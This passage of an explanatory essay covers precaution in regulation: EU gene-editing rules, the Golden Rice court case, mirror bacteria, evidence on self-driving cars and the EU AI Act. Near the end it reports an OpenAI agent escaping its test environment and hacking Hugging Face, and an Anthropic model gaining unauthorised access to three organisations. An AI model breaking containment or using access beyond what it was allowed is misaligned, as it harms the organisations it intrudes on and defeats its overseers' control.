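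Opponents complained in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) that the Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Category 1 seed will carry a label, but food made from the plants will not. Breeders also worry about patents. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, regret that the reform leaves out farm animals and microorganisms. England already has similar rules for plants, and Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) notes that the English law also provides a framework for animals.

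The regulation has been in force since 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. Until then, the old rules still cover edited plants while officials decide what information developers must submit.

### Are the crops safe?

The US National Academies published the most thorough review in 2016. Their committee examined more than 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops then on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones. The committee also compared the United States and Canada, where people had eaten modified food since the 1990s, with Britain and western Europe, where they had eaten little. It found no difference in cancer, obesity, kidney disease or food allergies that it could attribute to the crops. Such comparisons would probably reveal a large effect, though not a small one.

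Later experiments support the same conclusion. An EU-funded team fed rats a herbicide-tolerant maize for up to two years and reported in 2019 that it found no adverse effects. The main harms that the National Academies confirmed were agricultural. Weeds had become resistant to the herbicide that farmers sprayed on tolerant crops, and some insects to the built-in insecticides. Both harms come from how farmers use a trait, and a conventionally bred crop with the same trait could cause them too.

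This evidence supports the American approach of reviewing products, which the committee also recommended. It does not show that all future modified crops will be safe, because most of the crops on sale had one of two traits, herbicide tolerance or insect resistance. It also would not satisfy Taleb and colleagues, who fear a rare disaster that decades of good results cannot exclude. But they need a reason to fear such a disaster more from modified crops than from conventional breeding, which also creates new combinations of genes that spread.

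### Golden Rice and the cost of delay

Golden Rice contains added genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of this vitamin blinds and kills young children in countries where poor families eat little besides rice. Scientists announced the first version in 2000, and in July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow it commercially.

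On 17 April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the permit. Greenpeace, the farmers' group Masipag and others had petitioned for a *writ of kalikasan*, a legal remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. Bautista reports in *CA stops GMO production* that the judges cited the lack of "full scientific certainty" about the effects of Golden Rice and of an insect-resistant aubergine. According to Rappler, they halted both crops until the government agencies submitted "proof of safety" and of compliance with the law.

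The phrase about certainty echoes the Rio Declaration, but the court went further and treated uncertainty as sufficient reason to stop the crop, which is strong precaution. Taken literally, the court's standard is impossible to meet, because no food is known to be safe with full scientific certainty.

The judges had some grounds for wanting more scrutiny. ISAAA's *PhilRice Calls for Reversal of Court Decision on Golden Rice* lists approvals from regulators in the United States, Canada, and Australia and New Zealand, but these covered food safety, not the effects of growing the rice among Philippine varieties. The developer, the Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), is part of the Department of Agriculture, whose plant bureau issued the permit. These concerns might have justified an independent review with a deadline, but the court set no date and did not make clear what evidence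 would be enough.

In *766 more National Scientists, Academicians and top scientists signed the National Academy* (2024), the Philippine science academy, NAST PHL, objected that the ruling "unnecessarily delays" already overdue innovations. The court modified its decision in August 2024 but kept the ban on commercial planting, and PhilRice asked the Supreme Court to overturn it. Other modified crops have continued to win approval. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026), an account of a workshop on crop biotechnology for Philippine judges, reports that a rice with extra iron and zinc was approved in April 2026. ISAAA, which promotes such crops, organised the workshop with CropLife Philippines, an industry association, and representatives of the Supreme Court attended.

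In the best-known calculation of the harm from delaying Golden Rice, the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that a decade of delay had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million life-years in India. That would be about 23,000 deaths if each child who died lost 60 years, fewer than the millions that supporters of the rice often blame on its opponents. The estimate rests on the assumptions that the rice could have gone on sale in the early 2000s and that the people who needed it would have eaten it.

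The first assumption is doubtful. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that activists had not caused most of the delay, since breeders still had no variety that yielded well enough for farmers. Other researchers later found that the inserted DNA in one leading version had disrupted a gene involved in the plant's growth. The benefit of Golden Rice also depends on the alternatives. Vitamin A deficiency among young Filipino children fell from about 40% in 2003 to about 15% in 2008 without it, as the government handed out vitamin capsules and required companies to fortify some foods.

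Still, 15% of young children is a large number, and capsules miss some of them. The case for blaming regulation is strongest after 2021, when the Philippines had an approved variety that farmers had started to grow. The court stopped the planting before any trial had measured how far the rice reduces deficiency in ordinary villages, so nobody can say how many children the delay has harmed. The order also delayed the collection of that evidence.

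### Is Europe more precautionary than the United States?

Modified crops and the feed additive virginiamycin suggest that Europeans are more cautious than Americans, but these cases may not be typical, because people remember them for the disagreement. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, tested the idea on a random sample of risks.

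They collected 403 lists of risks from studies of risk perception and similar sources, removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, and drew 100 risks at random from the 2,878 that remained. Two researchers independently scored each risk for every year from 1970 to 2004: +1 if Europe had the stricter rules, −1 if the United States did, and 0 if the rules were equally strict or nobody could tell. They also rated their confidence in each judgement and settled disagreements by discussion.

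The average over all risks and years was −0.02, or +0.04 when weighted by confidence. Neither differs significantly from zero, and the sample is large enough to make a big average difference unlikely. The individual risks followed several patterns:

| Pattern, 1970–2004 | Risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe always stricter | 11 |
| United States always stricter | 9 |
| Shift towards greater strictness in Europe | 21 |
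| Shift towards greater strictness in the United States | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another pattern | 12 |

Europe became slightly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990, but by 2004 its lead was still less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1. The two researchers' scores differed by about 0.1 on average, although both found the same trend. The Regulatory Review describes a much larger reversal, in which the EU replaced the United States as the stricter regulator around 1990. That account is based on prominent cases, so both could be right if Europe became stricter mainly on the risks that attracted the most attention.

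The method has weaknesses. It gives a ban on a major pollutant the same weight as a rule about a minor leisure hazard. Hammitt and colleagues compared the rules on paper, not their enforcement, and they scored 12 risks as equal because they had found no information about them. These choices push the result towards zero. Even so, the study is good evidence against the idea that one side of the Atlantic is generally more cautious than the other. Fabry and Garbasso (2014), in *The Reality of Precaution*, summarise a later book by some of the same researchers, which also found that each side applies precaution selectively. The particular risk and the politics around it would be a better guide to how a government will regulate a new technology than which side of the Atlantic it is on.

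### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses mainly left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates of 10 to 50 years before anyone could.

In December 2024 the biologist Jack Szostak and 37 co-authors warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, because those defences work by recognising molecular shapes. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably could not infect them, and many antibiotics might not work against them. The scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures", as quoted by Common Dreams, unless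 compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also wanted funders not to support attempts to create them.

The main difference from Asilomar is that "Confronting risks of mirror life", the *Science* paper, rejects containment. In 1975 scientists relied on weakened bacteria that would die if they escaped. The paper argues that someone could later remove such a weakness, and that mirror bacteria with no natural enemies might persist in soil and water permanently. One objection is that the bacteria would starve, since most food in nature has the wrong handedness. According to the paper, however, some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and mirror bacteria able to photosynthesise would need little else.

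This is almost pure strong precaution, and campaigners against building superintelligence take a similar position. The case fits Gardiner's conditions unusually well, because nobody can estimate the probability of disaster, the worst outcome is catastrophic and irreversible, and society would lose little by giving up mirror bacteria. Their main use would be to produce mirror-image molecules for drugs, which chemists can already make in other ways, though at greater expense.

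Several of the warning's authors had once hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, according to the JCVI, the research institute founded by the geneticist Craig Venter. This makes self-interest an unlikely explanation for the warning, though it doesn't prove the danger is real. One of them, Kate Adamala, told Scientific American in *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that the remaining steps no longer depend on scientific breakthroughs "that might never happen".

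In February 2025 scientists returned to Asilomar for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, and many signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. *Planetary Protection & Biosafety* lists further meetings to scrutinise the original findings. Much of the debate since has been about where research should stop. Mirror-image proteins are harmless by themselves and could serve as long-lasting drugs, because the body's enzymes break them down slowly. But a mirror ribosome, which would assemble such proteins cheaply, would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. The biochemist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China builds mirror-image enzymes, has argued against stopping the molecular work.

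The condition about compelling evidence raises Kourilsky's problem again, since nobody can test a mirror bacterium without making one. Researchers can test some of the risk indirectly by exposing immune cells to mirror-image molecules, or by checking how well ordinary bacteria grow on nutrients without handedness. If those tests showed that the immune system copes, the case for a ban would weaken. If they confirmed the danger, voluntary restraint would not be enough. Some of the scientists behind the warning argue in Think Global Health that governments need to turn that restraint into lasting policy, because it is hard to see how anyone could stop a determined attacker from using the technology once it exists.

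## Self-driving cars: proof by testing or by use

A self-driving car is an AI system that nobody can fully assess until it drives among other people. Mirror bacteria present a similar problem, and the biologists who fear them oppose creating any. But governments have allowed self-driving cars on public roads. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary and the largest American operator, had driven more than 270 million miles with no human at the wheel. Few other AI systems have as detailed a public record of their failures.

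### Four sets of rules

Under a 1966 law, American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards and then start selling them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if it later finds a safety defect. The standards cover parts such as brakes and airbags, not how well software drives, so federal law doesn't require proof that a driverless car can drive. Since 2021 NHTSA has made operators report crashes, including many minor ones. Self-certification was still the rule in late 2026.

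California also requires permits in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one and a third for deployment. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. Either agency can suspend the permits it issues. Waymo has passed through all the stages. Since July 2026, police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, because there is no driver to fine.

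The EU requires type approval, which means a national authority must examine and certify a design before anyone can sell cars built to it. Rules adopted in 2022 extended this to fully driverless systems but capped each type at 1,500 vehicles a year. In September 2026 Waymo still described its first European services, in London and Munich, as plans.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires authorisation before use, and self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Ministers plan to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, but they announced in 2025 that pilot taxi services could start from spring 2026.

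American federal law allows a driverless car on the road even if nobody has proved it safe, but the Californian, European and British rules do not. Under all four, the most important evidence is very hard to get in advance.

### 275 million miles

In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how far a test fleet would have to drive to prove itself. Human drivers in the United States were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a self-driving car has a death rate of r per mile, the chance that it covers n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). At the human rate, that chance falls to 5% when:

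n = −ln(0.05) / r = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet of 100 self-driving cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no more deadly than human drivers.

Good cars would often fail this test. A car exactly as safe as the average driver would fail 95% of the time, a car twice as safe 78% of the time, and even a car ten times as safe about a quarter of the time. After one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and after two, to about 580 million.

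Other things a regulator might want to know take even longer to establish. The table shows how many miles a fleet must drive to establish each one, based on the human rates of deaths, injuries and crashes.

| What the fleet must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is no worse than people, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
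| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| It is 20% better than people | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that the regulator wants an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. If the cars' death rate were only 5% lower than that of human drivers, proving it would take 215 billion miles of driving.

The estimate takes 8.8 billion miles because it requires about 96 deaths. A regulator who demanded that much precision before approving the cars for use would have to accept roughly a hundred deaths in tests. A safety driver could prevent some of them, but the test would then measure the car and driver together. Proof this strict may therefore require use on the scale of a commercial service.

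Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". They recommended simulations, tests of particular scenarios and pilot studies, along with rules designed to change as results come in. They expected some uncertainty to remain whatever the method. Their argument is strongest for deaths. A fleet of moderate size can provide considerable evidence about injuries and crashes, and a regulator might reasonably accept fewer injuries as a sign of fewer deaths, although the rare failures that kill people may differ from the common ones that cause minor injuries.

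The British standard makes safety even harder to prove statistically. The average death rate includes drunk driving, and alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes in the American data. If a careful driver's death rate were lower by that much, the 275 million miles would rise to about 470 million. Nobody can calculate this benchmark properly, because nobody records how many miles people drive drunk.

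### Slightly safer or nearly perfect

RAND next studied how safe self-driving cars should be before the public may use them. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* describes 500 scenarios, which differ in how the cars are introduced, how people adopt them and how the cars improve.

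The early policy saved more lives in nearly all the short-term comparisons and in all the long-term ones. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* puts the difference at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

The 10% reduction itself accounts for little of this. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes a figure of about 35,200 American road deaths for the year before the study began. If every car in the country had driven itself from the first day, a 10% reduction would have saved about 3,500 people a year, or 105,000 over 30 years. Adoption would take decades, so the actual saving would be far smaller. Most of the benefit has to come from later improvement, and the model assumes that the cars improve faster if they are used earlier. If developers could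 learn as much from simulation and supervised testing, waiting would cause far fewer extra deaths.

The result also depends on whether the public would tolerate the remaining deaths. If self-driving cars were 10% safer than human drivers and did all the driving, they would still kill almost 32,000 people a year, and people could blame a company for every death. If a backlash stopped the programme, the lives it was expected to save would be lost.

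### Cruise

In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission let Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. On 2 October, a car driven by a human hit a woman crossing a street there and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began pulling the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

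A human driver caused the first collision, and few people could have avoided the second. But most people would have realised that someone was under the car. Cruise had driven about five million driverless miles by then without anyone discovering this fault, because the circumstances that exposed it were so unusual.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. It said Cruise had not shown officials the part of the video that showed the dragging, which Cruise disputed. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had never mentioned the dragging aloud. In November Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software. It later admitted filing a false report with NHTSA, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December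 2024.

California took 22 days to stop a deployment it had approved, much less time than regulators took to act on asbestos or the drug Makena. It would have acted sooner if officials had known immediately what had happened. A regulator that lets a company learn from deploying its product depends on the company to report failures, and the company has the strongest reason to hide those that might make it lose its permit.

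### Waymo's record

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and compares its crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The latest figures cover 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. The counts below are calculated from the crash reductions Waymo reports and include crashes that were someone else's fault.

| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
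|---|---|---|---|
| With any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| With a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and human drivers' crashes from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. The comparison does not adjust for the time of day or test how the cars perform in snow, which these cities rarely get.

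Waymo's safety gains vary by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and 88 rear-end crashes, compared with an expected 169. For head-on crashes that set off an airbag, the difference is still too small to rule out chance. An earlier peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), used the same approach on 56.7 million miles and found no type of crash in which Waymo was significantly worse than people.

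A company's claims about its own safety deserve some suspicion, but outside researchers have also studied Waymo's crashes. Eric Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, published *Rise of the machines* in July 2026. They read the federal reports for 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes serious enough that a human driver would probably have had to call the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 in almost 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports that this rate, 1.28 per million miles, was 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same places.

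IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means little because Waymo drove only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag, and human drivers with the average rate would have had about two crashes over that distance. For San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures cover different periods and define a crash differently, but the gap between them shows how much the choice of measure can change the result.

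The comparison also favors robotaxis because they have nobody inside to hurt when they are on their way to a passenger. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes in the federal data involved an empty car, and that this explained about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash injured someone. Waymo answers that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as crashes that caused injuries. That is a good answer, but empty cars probably still account for some of the reduction in injuries.

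This evidence is of little use for judging Waymo's competitors. Of the 159 crashes that IIHS judged serious enough to report, 50 involved Cruise and 10 involved Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, according to Carrier Management (2026). Only Waymo had published enough mileage data to convert such counts into crash rates. NHTSA's order requires companies to report crashes but not the miles they drove, so an operator with a bad record can keep its crash rate private.

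Fatal crashes are still too rare for a statistical comparison, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough to make one. Waymo must have passed RAND's 275 million miles in July 2026, given its current pace of over 4 million miles a week, reported by The Verge Today. But it has not passed RAND's test of driving that far without a death, because at least two people died in 2025, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe, Arizona, in crashes where someone else ran into a Waymo car.

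Waymo's record is also weak evidence for RAND's policy of early release, because most of the learning appears to have taken place before release. Over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, its rate of injury crashes was already 80% below the human rate, according to a study that Jang cites. Waymo had spent years testing with safety drivers and was far beyond the 10% mark when it opened to the public. The reduction has barely changed since, although Waymo has expanded into new cities and revised its method.

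### Recalls and crashes in 2026

The cars still make mistakes that a cautious human driver would not. In late 2025 Waymo recalled its fleet because cars had driven past stopped school buses, and the school district in Austin reported further cases after Waymo updated the software. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports another recall in June 2026, after several cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. Such recalls are usually software updates, which can reach every car quickly, but the first update doesn't always fix the problem, as the later cases in Austin show.

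In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child outside a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said the car had slowed from about 17 to 6 miles per hour. The child had minor injuries, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation.

In some of the worst recent crashes, another driver hit the robotaxi. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) gives Waymo's account of a July crash in which a car struck a pedestrian in Los Angeles and then swerved into a Waymo. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* reports that on 16 November a speeding car hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix and pushed it into a second Waymo, sending three people to hospital. Such stories will become more common as the fleet grows, even if the cars get safer, so readers can tell whether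 safety is improving only by comparing the number of crashes with the miles driven.

### What a general-purpose model has in common with a car

Regulators can learn from the use of self-driving cars because a crash harms only a few people, someone almost always notices it, the crash rate can be compared with that of human drivers, and the operator can take the whole fleet off the road. Some of these conditions also hold for a general-purpose AI model, depending on how its developer releases it and which harm is in question.

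An AI model's everyday mistakes, such as a wrong answer or faulty code, usually waste a little of one user's time or money, and a developer can find many of them by monitoring how the model is used. But a model that helps someone start a pandemic could do more damage in one failure than all the cars in the country do in a year. A single failure could also affect many self-driving cars, because thousands of them share the same software. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a new source of serious crashes, and an attacker who took over a fleet could cause many at once.

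Harm from chatbots is also harder to count than harm from self-driving cars. A dented car is visible, but someone who follows bad medical advice may never connect it with getting worse, and a criminal has no reason to report which model helped. Chatbots also have no obvious measure of use equivalent to miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) could estimate a rate of 1.67 incidents per million self-driving miles because mileage figures exist for California, though it also included incidents from other places. Only a chatbot's developer knows how many conversations took place, and a conversation about a recipe carries a different risk from one about a virus.

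Human baselines exist for particular jobs. A hospital can compare a model's diagnoses with those of its doctors, and a software company can compare error rates in code written by models and by programmers. A model that does only one such job, under supervision, is fairly similar to a robotaxi, so the case for learning by use is good. But no human baseline covers everything that a general-purpose model does for millions of people at once.

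A developer can recall a model it runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has released openly. In both cases, it cannot take back dangerous instructions the model has already given.

RAND's formula shows why use cannot supply the missing evidence about catastrophes. If a regulator would tolerate one catastrophe from a model every hundred years, showing with 95% confidence that the model meets this standard would take 300 years of use without a catastrophe, but developers replace their models within months. Car makers can partly avoid such a wait. They can count injuries when deaths are too rare, and Waymo writes a safety case before each release, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. AI developers can also write safety cases and study near misses, and some release a model to a few users first, as Anthropic did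 with Claude Mythos Preview. However, nobody yet knows how many near misses with an AI model correspond to one disaster.

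## The EU AI Act: duties by level of risk

Regulators can compare a robotaxi with human drivers because it does one job, but the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has to cover nearly every job that AI might do, from filtering spam to assessing asylum claims. The Act bans a few uses, requires companies to document the safety of systems for some others before selling them, and leaves most uses alone. The bans are a form of precaution, and the rest is mostly risk management, although companies have to produce the evidence of safety.

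The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines risk much as an engineer would, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. But the Act also counts damage to fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment, as harm, and many of the arguments about the Act start from that choice.

### Four levels

Article 5 contains the bans. Companies may not, for example, build face-recognition databases by scraping photographs from the internet, or use AI to infer their employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding missing people. A regulator can enforce most of these bans without showing that a particular system has harmed anyone.

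Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026 under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. They cover AI that produces child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people who have not consented. A company breaks these bans if it sells a system made to produce such material. It also breaks them if the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it. An ordinary image generator stays legal if its safeguards are good enough, so the bans include a risk-management test.

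High-risk systems are legal, but their makers must meet a long list of requirements. Some of these systems are safety components of products that already need checks, such as medical devices. The others have uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

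A third level requires only disclosure. Companies must make clear that a chatbot is a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake professionally must label it. The Act imposes almost no duties for other uses of AI, including most spam filters and video games.

The Digital Omnibus put off the high-risk rules by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for products. The main dates are now:

| Rules | Apply from |
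|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on sale before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| The two new bans | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

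Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their supervisory authorities, so companies would have had no settled way to comply. The EU's default during the delay is to let companies sell their products without the new checks, whereas strong precaution would have kept those products off the market until the standards were ready. Older laws on discrimination and data protection still apply in the meantime.

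### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a software company sells employers a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. Annex III lists recruitment, so the tool counts as high-risk however accurate it is. A provider, the company that develops or sells a system, can claim an exemption if its system performs only a narrow task, such as sorting files by format, but it must document its reasons and register the system. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, as a ranking tool does.

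*Article 9*, in the European Commission's current text, requires the provider to run a risk management system for as long as the tool exists. The provider starts by identifying the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a tool trained on an employer's past decisions might learn to mark down women or people who took time off to care for a relative. The provider must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as recruiters rejecting everyone outside the top 20 without reading their applications.

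Next, the provider must reduce the risks, first by changing the design as far as is technically feasible. It might remove details that reveal an applicant's sex, or retrain the tool on more balanced data. If some risk remains, the provider adds controls, such as a warning when a recruiter skips too many applications, and gives employers instructions and perhaps training. It must test the tool before selling it, using measures and thresholds it chose in advance.

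The residual risk must then be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 doesn't specify who judges this, but in practice the provider does. It also sets no numerical limit, such as a maximum gap between the scores of equally qualified men and women. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting the phrase in light of the British rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable, which would at least give providers a test for when to stop adding safeguards.

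The provider must then show that the tool meets the requirements, which is called conformity assessment. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* describes a procedure in which the provider checks its own quality management and technical file. The provider also signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark, and registers the tool in an EU database.

Under *Article 43*, in the European Commission's text of the Act, providers assess their own systems in seven of the eight areas of Annex III, so no outsider checks these systems before they go on sale. Providers of biometric systems may assess themselves only if they have fully applied official standards, and otherwise they need an independent assessor. Products such as medical devices follow their existing procedures, which often involve an independent assessor. The Commission can extend outside assessment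 to the seven self-assessed areas if self-assessment works badly.

Many of the dossiers that companies filed under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, had gaps, even though the companies knew an agency might read them. This gives some reason to expect gaps in AI providers' own assessments too. The provider of a hiring tool, for example, has the same motive to save money on tests, and it also chooses the thresholds the tool must pass.

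Once the tool is in use, the provider must collect data on how it performs and report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Authorities can demand the technical file and order the provider to withdraw the tool. If the provider substantially changes the tool, it must repeat the assessment, unless the tool is a self-learning system and the provider planned and documented the changes at the start.

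This monitoring depends on somebody noticing the harm. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool, and rejected applicants may be able to demand an explanation of the tool's role. But they can't see how the tool scored everyone else, so discrimination is hard to spot. Withdrawing the tool also doesn't give people the jobs they missed.

A provider that sells the first copy of its tool before 2 December 2027 can avoid most of these steps. Under the Digital Omnibus, it may keep selling the tool after that date, and the high-risk rules apply only if it significantly changes the design. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption might lead a provider to put off a redesign that would make its tool fairer, because the new version would need the full assessment. American chemicals law created a similar incentive in 1976 by exempting existing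 substances.

### General-purpose models

Nobody can classify a general-purpose model by its use, because it has too many. The Act therefore places duties on the model itself, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. A model with 100 billion parameters would cross the line after about 17 trillion tokens:

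6 × (100 × 10^9) × (17 × 10^12) ≈ 1.02 × 10^25

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission may designate models below the threshold that do.

Vargas and De Gregorio count this threshold, along with the bans, among the Act's precautionary elements. It applies before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous, and the developer has to rebut the presumption. Its advantage is that developers can estimate how much computing they will use before training starts, while dangerous abilities may appear only in tests. But as training methods improve, a new model below the threshold may be more capable than an old one above it.

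Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by having testers try to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A Code of Practice that independent experts wrote in 2025 gives the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Under the code, companies must examine at least four dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and large-scale manipulation. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk and promise to go ahead only with models that meet them.

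Signatories also send a report on each new model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. The report resembles a safety case, but the developer can release the model without waiting for a reply. According to the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, such codes have "limited legal effect". Developers may rely on the Code to show that they comply, but signing it doesn't create a legal presumption that they do.

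Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Even so, a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model. Under *Article 93* (European Commission), officials may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before asking for safeguards against a systemic risk, they need an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern". They could perhaps try to hold back a release they knew about, but they would have to take the initiative and give reasons. The Commission therefore has to justify intervening, although the developer has to produce the evidence.

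In September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly raised the possibility of a model recall "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would not reach copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, describes requests about two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

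Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One obstacle is probably its exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but if an agent broke out of a closed test, its developer could argue that it was never meant to operate in the real world. If that argument succeeds, the Act has the same gap as the 1938 drug law, which let thalidomide reach American patients as an experimental product.

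### Is the Act really based on risk?

Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, supports risk-based regulation but argues that important parts of the Act don't follow it. Ebers, a professor of IT law, discloses support from CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, and describes the research as independent. Ebers mainly objects that the Act does not weigh benefits against risks, relies on little empirical evidence, and assigns systems to broad categories instead of judging each case. Ebers also considers the separate rules for general-purpose models inconsistent with a risk-based approach because, in Ebers's view, such an approach should regulate applications rather than a technology.

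The complaint about benefits is a good one, because a provider under Article 9 lists the risks of its hiring tool but not those of the recruiters it would replace. If the recruiters discriminate more than the tool does, keeping the tool off the market also causes harm, and the procedure doesn't require anyone to count that harm. By contrast, regulators of self-driving cars ask whether the cars are safer than human drivers.

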